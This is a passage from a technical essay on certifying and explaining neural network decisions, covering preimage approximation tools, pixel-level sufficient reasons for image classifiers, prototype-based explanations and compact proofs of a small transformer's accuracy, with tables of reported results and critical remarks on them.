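| VCAS | 3 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 | 22 | 11.5 |
| Landing | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 | 90 | 72.3 |
| Formation flying | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 | 43 | 41.5 |

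Coverage here means the share of the decision region inside the chosen box that the polytopes cover, with all possible inputs counted equally. The program stops when it reaches a target coverage, which was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others, so the results to compare are the number of polytopes and the time taken. The target for the outer bounds was 110% or 125% of the region's volume. This can be easy to reach, because if the region fills four fifths of the box, the box itself already meets the 125% target.

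More inputs generally meant more polytopes, but the number of inputs isn't the only cause. Landing and formation flying both have eight inputs, yet formation flying needed seven times as many polytopes for its inner bound. Its network has four times as many units, and each polytope must satisfy six inequalities about the scores instead of three. The count also rose with the size of the box. Doubling the permitted range of the pole's angular velocity raised it from 25 to 66, and tripling one range in the formation task raised it from 211 to 677. The count for the formation task also climbs steeply as the target approaches 100%, whereas for pole balancing it grows roughly in proportion to the target.

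Much of PREMAP's speed comes from how it chooses its cuts. A separate comparison tested it against Invprop, a program that puts more work into tightening the bounds on each piece. For the pole-balancing inner bound, Invprop needed 81 polytopes and PREMAP needed 25. On the formation task, Invprop had covered 44% of the region after six minutes, while PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds.

### Why exact preimages stop at small networks

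An exact preimage is a list of polytopes that together make up exactly the decision region. Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages in 2020 by dividing the input space into the pieces on which the network is linear and solving for the region in each. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method took about 53 minutes per answer for the parking network and 106 minutes per network for VCAS. It produced an average of 13 polytopes for parking and 131 for VCAS, where the counts ranged from 49 to 253. It couldn't handle the three larger control networks.

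With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into linear pieces. A line added to k others crosses each of them at most once, so it adds at most k + 1 pieces. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 pieces. In general, m units with n inputs make at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. When there are at least as many inputs as units, this sum is 2^m, so every combination of on and off may occur.

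| Network | Inputs that vary | First-layer units | Most linear pieces from the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 211 |
| VCAS | 3 | 21 | 1,562 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 64 | 679,121 |
| Landing | 8 | 64 | about 5 billion |
| Formation flying | 8 | 256 | about 4 × 10^14 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 100 | about 10^30 |

These are upper limits, and a trained network has fewer pieces inside a small box. But each additional layer can divide every piece again, and the exact method has to examine all the pieces that occur. PREMAP can cover many pieces with one polytope, because its linear bound only has to show that the classifier's answer is the same throughout that polytope.

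However, part of the measured speed-up must come from the software. Fifty-three minutes is a long time for at most 211 pieces, and the exact method took almost the same time for each parking lot, although the number of polytopes in the lists ranged from 7 to 20.

### Neighbourhoods of images

Splitting on inputs doesn't scale to images. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would give 2^784 pieces, and even trying every pixel to find the best next cut can use up a graphics card's memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore split on units for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and layers of 100 units. The box contained every image in which no pixel differed from a given image by more than a set amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. They sought an inner bound on the part of the box classified correctly, with a target of 75%.

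| Largest change per pixel | Without multipliers: polytopes | Coverage | With multipliers: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 40 | 75.6% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 290 | 75.1% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box by about 10^52, yet 40 polytopes were still enough. Zhang and colleagues let a patch of pixels take any values and fixed the rest. A central 3 × 3 patch needed one polytope, but for a 4 × 4 patch, where only 16 pixels vary, 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the region. For images, the number of inputs that vary is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of units that can switch within the box probably matters more, and large changes to a few central pixels can switch many of them. Corner patches were easier, with seven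 polytopes covering 86% of the region for a 7 × 7 patch.

All these results describe only the surroundings of one image, not the whole region of images that the network classifies as a particular digit.

### Larger networks in 2025

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) makes the method fast enough for convolutional networks. Its program, PREMAP2, mainly changes how the unit to split is chosen. It favours units whose enclosing lines are loose and strongly affect the result, because how evenly a split divides the sampled points doesn't show how much it will improve the bounds. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a piece has too few, and skips slow calculations on pieces where the samples indicate no gain. In tests that switched off each change in turn, the new way of choosing units helped most.

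The researchers tested two networks that classify traffic signs in 32 × 32 pixel images. One was fully connected, with three layers of 300 units. The other had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 28,800 units in its first layer. Patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours while the rest of the image stayed fixed. The table gives the share of tests in which each program's inner bound reached 90% coverage within ten minutes. ProbSpec, another preimage program, cuts only inputs.

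| Program | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |

Some of these tests need no cuts. Among the rest, PREMAP2 succeeded in 79% and 68% of tests, compared with 32% and 30% for PREMAP. Björklund and colleagues had to add support for convolutional networks to the original PREMAP to make the comparison.

The method handles networks with tens of thousands of units, but these tests varied at most 36 pixels, or 108 colour values. Splitting on units is still a poor choice for some small tasks, since one cut on an input can settle several units at once. In the formation-flying task, PREMAP2 covered 47% of the region in ten minutes, whereas the original program had reached 75% in about three minutes by cutting inputs.

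### Proven polytopes, estimated coverage

The guarantee for each polytope comes from the linear bounds and doesn't depend on sampling. It assumes exact arithmetic, so the earlier concerns about rounding apply. The programs estimate coverage by drawing random points from the box and counting how many fall in the polytopes and how many in the decision region.

Sampling can't rule out a small gap. For one digit image with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, the verifier α-β-CROWN timed out before determining whether the classification could change. PREMAP found two polytopes in three seconds that covered 100% of the box "up to sampling error". If a fresh sample of 10,000 points all fell inside the polytopes, we could be 95% confident that they missed no more than about 0.03% of the box's volume. That result wouldn't prove that the classification is correct everywhere in the box, and an attacker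 would search for the exceptions.

Coverage can be calculated exactly when the network has few inputs. Because the polytopes don't overlap, their volumes can be added. The 2023 algorithm calculates the exact volume once the estimate reaches the target. With this method, Zhang and colleagues used two polytopes to prove that the parking network gives the right answer on at least 95.2% of the first parking lot. In a VCAS scenario where the two aircraft were moving apart vertically, six polytopes covered 90.8% of the inputs, and the output was proved to be "clear of conflict" throughout them.

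The 2024 version of this algorithm uses the estimated volume instead, although the paper still claims that a positive result is always correct. For pole balancing and landing, the paper reports estimates of 90.0% against a target of 90%. If each estimate used 10,000 independent samples, for example, its standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below the target.

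PREMAP2 reports confidence intervals for its estimates. With 2,000 samples per piece, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tests. It can also give some inputs more weight, for example patches no brighter than the rest of the photograph, so that coverage is closer to the share of realistic inputs, but this makes the estimates less precise. In one test, Björklund and colleagues estimated how often a network with five inputs predicts a high income for men and for women. They conclude that the gap always exceeds their fairness threshold of 0.15. However, their average bounds are 0.669 to 0.685 for men and 0.511 to 0.532 for women, which allow a gap anywhere from 0.137 to 0.174, including values below the threshold.

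### Regions from a solver's proof

We can also start from one input and obtain a region from the proof that the network classifies it correctly. For the input (0.9, 0.6) in the two-input example, a solver checks whether the network could answer "no". The input gives the constraints x ≥ 0.9 and y ≥ 0.6, and the network and the answer "no" give p ≥ x − y and p + x + 2y < 2.

Twice the first constraint plus the second gives 2x + y ≥ 2.4, but the two constraints from the network together give 2x + y < 2. These contradict each other, so the answer must be "yes". The same contradiction arises for any input with 2x + y ≥ 2, not just for the values 0.9 and 0.6, so the network provably answers "yes" throughout the region this inequality describes.

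Logicians call such a statement a Craig interpolant. It follows from the constraints on the input, contradicts the constraints for the wrong answer, and mentions only variables that appear in both. Here the interpolant covers a quarter of the square, while the largest box inside the region covers an eighth. A different proof can give a different region. If the solver uses p ≥ 0 instead of p ≥ x − y, we get x + 2y ≥ 2. When a proof considers several combinations of units, the interpolant may join inequalities with both "and" and "or", so the region can be non-convex rather than a single polytope.

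Space explanations, proposed in 2025, use this approach to explain a single classification. Murray and co-authors had earlier used interpolants for inner and outer descriptions of preimages. According to Zhang and colleagues, the running time of Murray's method grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Interpolation can't begin until a solver completes a proof, whereas PREMAP has a valid, though possibly empty, inner bound after its first calculation.

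### Fewer pieces, longer conditions

Slanted sides avoid the staircase that boxes form along a boundary that depends on several inputs, but a polytope's description is much longer than a box's. A box needs two limits per input, and a PREMAP polytope adds one inequality for every rival answer, each with a constant and a coefficient for every input. The table compares how many of these numbers the inner bounds above contain with the number of weights and constants in the network. The counts include any redundant conditions, but for the digit network they leave out the pixel limits and the cuts from split units.

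| Task | Polytopes | Numbers in the description | Numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4 | 52 | 144 |
| VCAS | 15 | 570 | 303 |
| Pole balancing | 66 | 858 | 4,610 |
| Landing | 97 | 4,171 | 4,996 |
| Formation flying | 677 | 47,390 | 70,152 |
| Digit, changes up to 0.09 | 563 | about 4 million | about 130,000 |

Only the parking and pole-balancing descriptions are much shorter than their networks. The digit description is about 30 times as long as its network, and it covers three quarters of a small neighbourhood of one image.

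With two inputs, the polytopes can be readable. Before any cuts, PREMAP's outer bound for the first parking lot is roughly x at most 1.24 and y at most 1.18, with a third inequality that trims the far corner. The real lot is the square where both are at most 1, so this task hardly needs slanted sides. An inequality that combines eight inputs is harder to understand than a box, though it may replace thousands of boxes.

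The format is more useful to machines. Someone who receives a polytope and the lines used for each unit can check it by repeating one pass of linear bounds, without a new search. Testing whether an input belongs to the list is equally simple. Björklund and colleagues combined an inner and an outer bound to sort the inputs of a two-input network that flags unfamiliar data. Computing an inner bound of 90% took 6.9 seconds, and computing an outer bound of 110% took 2.9 seconds.

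They also displayed volumes as a map. For a speed-limit sign, they moved a 4 × 4 patch across the image and estimated, at each position, what share of all possible patch contents left the classification unchanged. A patch near the "5" changed the classification slightly more often than patches elsewhere. The map has one number per position and is much easier to read than the inequalities, but its numbers are sampled estimates.

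## Image networks: pixels that suffice within a small distance

A list of pixels can describe the neighbourhood of an image much more briefly than polytopes can. If the listed pixels keep their exact values, the classifier's answer stays the same when all the others change slightly.

### A guarantee with a limit on change

Suppose a network gives the answer c to an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A set A of pixels suffices within a distance ε if the network also answers c on every image x′ for which

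- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each pixel i in A
- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i outside A.

If removing any one pixel from A breaks this guarantee, A is a distance-restricted sufficient reason. Setting ε = 1 gives the original definition, which Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2019 and which lets a free feature take any value in its range. A smaller ε weakens the guarantee, because the answer has to stay the same on fewer images. Any set that suffices for one ε also suffices for every smaller one, so the smallest reason never grows as ε falls. If no change of up to ε anywhere in the image alters the answer, the empty set suffices, so the reason contains no pixels.

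In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) mapped this effect for one handwritten 0. They lowered ε step by step and coloured the pixels that became free at each step, and the shape of the 0 appeared in the map. At ε = 0.01 every pixel was free. They acknowledge that ε is hard to choose, because a large value frees hardly any pixels and a small one frees nearly all.

They limit the changes partly because they consider a guarantee for every possible input unnecessary and unrealistic. An unlimited guarantee also takes a lot of computation. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2019 work handled networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that told two digits apart. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) computed unlimited reasons for networks that recognise all ten digits, but these networks had only four to six layers of eight or ten units.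 Its program first tries to free each pixel with interval arithmetic and calls a solver only if that fails. On the largest network, this reduced the time for 20 images from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. Solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost all the remaining time is spent on the interval calculations and the work around them.

### One pixel at a time

VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, follows the one-pass procedure from 2019 but lets the freed pixels vary only by up to ε. It makes one verifier call per pixel, or 784 calls for a digit image with 784 pixels. In their nine-pixel illustration, pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 can be freed, which leaves {4, 5, 8} as the reason. Each failed call also returns an altered image that the network classifies differently, so every pixel in the reason comes with an example of how the answer can change if that pixel varies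 too.

Testing every pixel separately and freeing all those that pass would be faster, but it is unsound. Suppose two pixels, a and b, both have the value 0.5, the network outputs "yes" when a + b ≥ 0.85, and ε is 0.1. If only one pixel varies, the sum is at least 0.9, so each pixel passes the test. If both vary, the sum can fall to 0.8 and change the output, so one of them has to stay fixed.

The order of the tests can also change the length of the reason. Let a third pixel, c, also have the value 0.5, and let the network answer "yes" when a + b + 2c ≥ 1.8. The sum starts at 2, so it can fall by at most 0.2 without changing the answer. Freeing a or b can lower the sum by 0.1, and freeing c can lower it by 0.2. If we test c first, it becomes free and the reason is a and b. If we test a and b first, both become free and the reason is c alone.

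VeriX therefore tests the least sensitive pixels first. To measure sensitivity, it blacks out or inverts one pixel at a time and records how much the network's confidence in its answer drops. The table compares this order with a random one. It also includes a version of VeriX whose verifier only computes bounds and can fail to confirm true statements. The table's other method is Anchors, the sampling method from 2018, which provides no proof and has no ε.

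| Method | Digits, ε = 0.05: pixels in the reason | Seconds | Traffic signs, ε = 0.005: pixels in the reason | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| VeriX, sensitivity order, bounds only | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |

On digits, the better order shortened the average reason by more than a third. The bounds-only version is still sound, because it keeps a pixel fixed whenever the bounds are inconclusive, but this nearly doubled the length of the reasons. On traffic signs, using only bounds made little difference, probably because ε was ten times smaller and the bounds were tight enough.

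Wu and colleagues also tested the anchors by keeping their pixels fixed and overlaying the rest of each image with other images from the dataset. The network's answer stayed the same across all 1,000 overlays for only 37 of 100 digit anchors and 15 of 100 traffic-sign anchors. They list their own VeriX reasons as 100% robust, but that figure covers only changes within ε. Overlays change pixels by far more, so VeriX doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same under them.

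The reasons for traffic signs are mostly inside the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right". Those for digits include many background pixels, though a person explaining the decision would probably point only to the ink. For an image of a 2, the reason includes dark pixels along the left and in the middle, which presumably rule out a 0 or a 3.

### How close is a reason to the smallest one?

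Even with a good order, VeriX may miss the smallest reason. Finding the smallest reason for a neural network's prediction is so hard that Bassan and Katz (2022) calculate a lower limit on its size instead, in *Towards Formal Approximated Minimal Explanations of Neural Networks*.

If changing one feature alone can alter the answer, every reason must contain that feature. If changing two features together can alter the answer but changing either one alone cannot, every reason must contain at least one of the two. A verifier can check both conditions fairly quickly because nearly all the features are fixed. The lower limit on the size of a reason is the number of such single features plus the smallest number of features that includes at least one from every such pair.

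In the three-pixel example, the pairs are a with c and b with c. Pixel c belongs to both, so the lower limit is one. This proves that no reason is smaller than {c} and that {a, b} is at most twice the smallest size. Bassan and Katz worked with the unlimited guarantee, but the argument is the same for changes within ε. An image with 784 pixels has over 300,000 pairs to check.

### Freeing pixels in batches

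VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, reduces the number of verifier calls by testing pixels in blocks. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), it tries to free half of the remaining pixels together and splits the block again if that fails. If an image has 1,024 pixels and only the last must stay fixed, VeriX+ needs 20 calls instead of 1,024. The saving is much smaller when the necessary pixels are scattered across the image. VeriX+ still depends on the order of the pixels and on an exact solver that runs only on CPUs.

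FAME replaces most of these calls with a calculation that frees many pixels at once. For each rival answer, it computes a linear function of the pixels that is never below the rival's lead over the network's answer, using the same kind of straight-line bounds on ReLU units as PREMAP. Varying a pixel by up to ε can raise this function by at most ε times the size of that pixel's coefficient. Because the function is linear, the maximum increases for several pixels add up. A set of pixels can be free together if, for every rival, the function is negative at the original image and the set's total maximum increase is no larger than the function's distance below zero there. Boumazouza and colleagues call this test a batch certificate.

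Freeing as many pixels as possible is then a knapsack problem. With one rival, freeing the pixels that use the least budget first is optimal, for the same reason that the greedy method finds the shortest term for a threshold unit. With several rivals, every pixel uses part of several budgets, and the problem is NP-hard. At each step, FAME greedily frees the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. The paper's example has two rivals and three pixels.

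| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, using 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12, so it stays fixed. On the four networks in the main experiments, an exact knapsack solver freed at most about nine more pixels on average than the rule in a single round and took roughly ten times as long.

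The linear bound is loose when it has to hold while every pixel varies, so FAME computes it for images in which at most m pixels change, and tries different values of m. For example, a ReLU unit that computes a + b + c − 1.25 has a sum of 0.25 when all three pixels are 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the unit can switch off if all three pixels vary, but not if only two do. A unit that can't switch needs no approximation. After freeing a batch of pixels, the program recomputes the bound for images in which those pixels and at most m others vary, and looks for another batch. The contributions of the pixels freed earlier still count towards the total.

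When no further batch passes, FAME tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using only the bound. An exact stage can follow, in which quick attacks search for altered images that prove certain pixels necessary and VeriX+ checks the rest. FAME needs no traversal order in advance, because the greedy rule works one out from the costs, though the last pass over single pixels still follows an order. Boumazouza and colleagues claim more broadly that their method needs no traversal order.

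### Results on shared networks

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks from the VeriX+ work. Two are fully connected, with two hidden layers of ten units each, and two are convolutional, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 20 units. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common signs. Accuracy ranges from 86% to 96%. The averages exclude images that the network classifies the same way under every change within ε.

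| Network | ε | VeriX+: size | Seconds | FAME, bounds only: size | Seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

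These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the original VeriX, which used a different ε for traffic signs and a different computer.

FAME's reasons are between 5% and 29% shorter than VeriX+'s on three networks and 6% longer on the fourth, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. Even when no pixel can be dropped from a VeriX+ reason, FAME's can be shorter because the two programs free pixels in different orders. Without the exact stage, FAME was up to 25 times as fast.

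For the fully connected sign network, the average reason had 243 pixels after one round of batch freeing but 333 after all the rounds. Further rounds can only free more pixels, which makes a reason smaller, so the two averages probably cover different images.

The paper reports that FAME's results are, on average, 44 pixels away from a reason with nothing left to drop for the fully connected digit network, and 104 for the convolutional one. But its table lists these numbers as the size of a "candidate set", apparently the pixels still in doubt before VeriX+ runs. Judging by the final sizes, this exact stage removed only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on average. On the convolutional sign network it removed none and took more than two minutes per image. So the bounds alone came very close to a reason that can't be shortened by dropping pixels. It is unknown how close they came to the smallest reason,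 since measuring that would require a lower limit like the one by Bassan and Katz.

### A residual network for colour photographs

The largest network in the paper is ResNet-2B, which classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. It has five convolutional layers, two fully connected ones and shortcuts that add a layer's input to a later output. Its training included attacks that changed each colour value by up to 2/255, and the tests set ε to the same distance. Freeing one of an image's 1,024 pixels lets all three of its colour values vary.

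A single round of batch freeing released an average of 5.5 pixels over 100 images. Repeated rounds released 476, or 46% of the image, and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. This difference is the clearest evidence that recomputing the bounds matters. But the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds single-pixel tests and so should free at least as many. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Depending on which figure is right, the average reason contains 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels.

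Nobody has measured how far these reasons are from minimal or from the smallest possible. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, and the paper reports no estimate from attacks. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to loose bounds and expect tighter ones to help. The proofs are still sound, so changing the free pixels by up to 2/255 can't alter the answer, but a reason that keeps between half and three quarters of a photograph is a poor summary of it.

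### What one reason covers

A typical reason for the fully connected digit network fixes 224 pixels and lets the other 560 vary by up to 0.05 in either direction. With real-valued pixels, fixing any of them gives a region with zero volume, so we measure coverage by counting images with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Each free pixel then has at most 25 permitted levels, and the reason covers no more than about one in 10^1105 of all possible images. By comparison, the three-pixel reason for a 0 in the binary network covered an eighth of that network's possible images.

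Coverage of real data is hardly better. To be covered, another digit would have to match 224 pixels exactly and every other pixel to within 5%. Geng and colleagues had already found that no test image was within their chosen distance of any training image. A list with one reason for every training image would cover little more than those images and would be hundreds of times longer than the dataset's list of labels.

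These papers call free pixels "irrelevant", which can also mislead. A pixel that is free within a small distance may still matter a great deal if it changes from black to white. Few units switch on or off within that distance, so the network is close to linear there. I think a reason therefore mostly lists the pixels with the largest coefficients around that one image, and these may have little to do with what makes a 2 look like a 2.

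An engineer can use a local guarantee to find which parts of one input the stability of the decision depends on. The guarantee isn't meant to describe the class. If an attacker can't touch the pixels in the reason, for example, no small change elsewhere can alter the answer. The altered images from failed checks are also useful for debugging. For these purposes, proof matters more than coverage, and a guarantee over all possible images would often be too strict to leave many pixels free to vary.

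Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centreline from images of 27 × 54 pixels. Because the output is a number, a pixel counts as free if the estimate stays within a set tolerance. The reasons followed the centreline and a more distant line, and also included empty ground near the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line is informative.

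They also suggest that modest changes in brightness due to weather won't compromise taxiing. The guarantee doesn't support this, because weather changes the whole picture, including the pixels that must stay exactly the same under the reason. Whenever the reason isn't empty, some permitted change to the whole picture pushes the estimate outside the tolerance.

Local guarantees can miss large-scale faults too. The three-pixel reason exposed images of a 1 that the binary network classified as 0, which small changes to a normal 0 would not have revealed. Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a skin-disease classifier that appears to rely on lesions but might depend on skin tone. A proof with a small ε could miss that dependence, because two skin tones may differ by much more than ε.

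### Prototypes instead of pixels

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) state reasons in terms of prototypes, because people don't usually explain a picture by listing several hundred pixels. Prototypes are parts of training images that a network has learned to use for comparison. They studied ProtoPNet, which turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to every prototype. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these values.

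ProtoPNet normally explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest values. Soria and colleagues show that this can mislead. Their example has two kinds of penguin and five prototypes, which they name for convenience.

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Value in image 1 | Value in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
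| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

A royal penguin's beak is the prototype that best matches both image 1 and image 2. Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", while image 2 scores 137 and 115. The usual explanation, limited to one prototype, cites only this beak, so it doesn't explain why "royal" scores higher in image 1 but not in image 2.

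To guarantee the answer, their simplest method lists prototypes in order of value, highest first, until no other answer is possible. A prototype outside the list can have any value from zero up to the lowest value on the list. With only the royal's beak listed, the others could reach 8, so the answer is still uncertain. Adding the neck patch, which has a value of 3, limits the others to 3. In the worst case, "emperor" then scores 81 and "royal" scores 95, so the two prototypes suffice. The neck patch is evidence for "emperor", but it belongs in the reason because its low value limits the values of all the unlisted prototypes.

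Two other methods choose pairs of a patch and a prototype. Because the distances between prototypes are known, a patch's distance from one prototype limits its distance from the others. One method calculates these limits with the triangle inequality, and the other encloses the patch's position in a sphere. None of the three methods needs a solver, and the guarantee covers any image that meets the stated conditions, not only images within ε of the original. However, the conditions fix similarity scores at exact values, so few other images will meet them.

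The table gives the average sizes with the triangle inequality for correct and incorrect decisions, and the average number of prototypes the simplest method needed over all decisions.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Pairs, correct decisions | Pairs, incorrect decisions | Prototypes, simplest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98% | 6.2 | none sampled | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 83% | 6.6 | 19.4 | 41.4 |
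| Stanford Cars | 90% | 992 | 31,634 | 24.9 |
| CUB200 birds | 84% | 671 | 98,000 | 239.3 |

The short reasons for digits and CIFAR-10 are encouraging. But the CIFAR-10 network turns the whole image into a single patch, so its prototypes are closer to whole pictures than to parts such as beaks. On every dataset except MNIST, the simplest method needed more than ten prototypes on average, so the top ten prototypes usually displayed generally don't guarantee the decision.

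For misclassified birds, the reason included every pair of patch and prototype. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long reason could indicate an unreliable decision, and they cite earlier work that used the size of reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs. They concede that reasons with thousands of parts are arguably too large for people to use. They attribute the size to the networks, which need that many comparisons before an answer is certain. Outside the penguin example, the prototypes have no names, so even with a short reason, the reader has to work out what each matching patch has in common with the image.

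## A small transformer: proofs that do not list regions

A sufficient reason for a single image can include hundreds of pixels and still cover almost no other input. Instead of listing regions, we could prove what share of all inputs a network gets right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

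Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, called tokens. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Although the networks' weights are real-valued, there are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. This makes the task a good test of shorter proofs, because we know the exact accuracy that their results should approach.

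### How the network finds the largest token

Each network has one layer and 8,320 weights. It turns every token into a list of 32 numbers and adds a second list that depends on the token's position. An attention head then gives each token a score that depends on that token and on the last token in the sequence. Softmax turns the four scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Each token contributes to the score of every possible answer, and the head averages these contributions, weighted by the shares. The last token also adds to the answer scores without going through the head. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

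Because the transformer has only one layer, we can multiply its weight matrices together to get three 64 × 64 tables, plus two small ones for position. The attention table shows the score of each token for each possible last token. The copying table shows how much each token adds to each answer, and the direct table shows how much the last token adds on its own.

Gross and colleagues used these tables to reverse-engineer how the network solves the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in value, almost regardless of the last token, so each token gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a token one step smaller. In the copying table, a token's score for itself is about 22 higher than its average score for other answers. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest token and copies it.

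For the sequence 30, 5, 8, 29, these averages give 30 a share of 77% and 29 nearly all the rest. The answer "30" then leads "29" by about 22 × (0.77 − 0.23), or 12. For 30, 29, 29, 29, the share of 30 falls to 53% and its lead to about 1.5. Entries in the direct table are typically 2.5 in size, so they could reverse that lead. So sequences with several tokens just below the largest are probably among the hardest.

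### From brute force to cases

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a written argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program and don't count the time spent studying the network. In the table, v is the number of different tokens (64), k is the length of the sequence (4) and d is the width of the network (32).

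| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
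| Sub-cubic, cheapest attention bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, so each extra token in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. (The published count seems high. One run should take roughly 50,000 operations, which gives about 2^40 in total, still some 30,000 times the cubic proof.)

The cubic proof only checks sequences with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. We can see why this is enough by first ignoring position. A wrong answer's lead over the right one is a weighted average over the tokens plus a direct contribution from the last token. Multiplying this lead by the softmax total doesn't change its sign and turns it into a sum with one separate term per token. Suppose this sum is positive for the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31, so the network is wrong. Replacing both 20 and 7 with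 whichever has the larger term can't lower the sum, so the network must also be wrong on 50, 20, 20, 31 or on 50, 7, 7, 31. If it is right on both of those, it is therefore right on the original sequence.

There are 87,360 combinations of a largest, a last and a third token. For each, the program tries every possible number of copies of the third token and assumes the worst order. It therefore checks at most a few hundred thousand cases instead of 16.8 million sequences, but it counts some sequences that the network gets right as wrong. For example, if the network fails on 30, 29, 29, 29, the proof also counts 30, 29, 12, 29 as wrong, although the lead there is much larger.

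Even looping over three tokens takes too much computation for the sub-cubic proofs. These proofs rely on small tokens getting little attention. The program groups all tokens at least a chosen distance below the largest and treats each as contributing whatever the group's most harmful member would. It also bounds the direct table separately, taking the worst last token for each answer instead of checking every pair of last and largest tokens.

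Treating parts separately can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose one quantity is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and another is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, give or take 1 depending on z. Their sum is never below 9. But minimising each separately gives 0 and −1, which add up to −1, because the two minima use different values of y. We can fix this by moving the second quantity's average for each y into the first before minimising. The first is then always 10, and the leftover is at worst −1, which gives 9 again. This regrouping raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

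The advantage over brute force grows quickly with sequence length. Gross and colleagues trained more networks for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and reused the proofs.

| Tokens in the sequence | Brute force: operations | Cubic proof: operations | Cubic proof: certified accuracy | Sub-cubic proof: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
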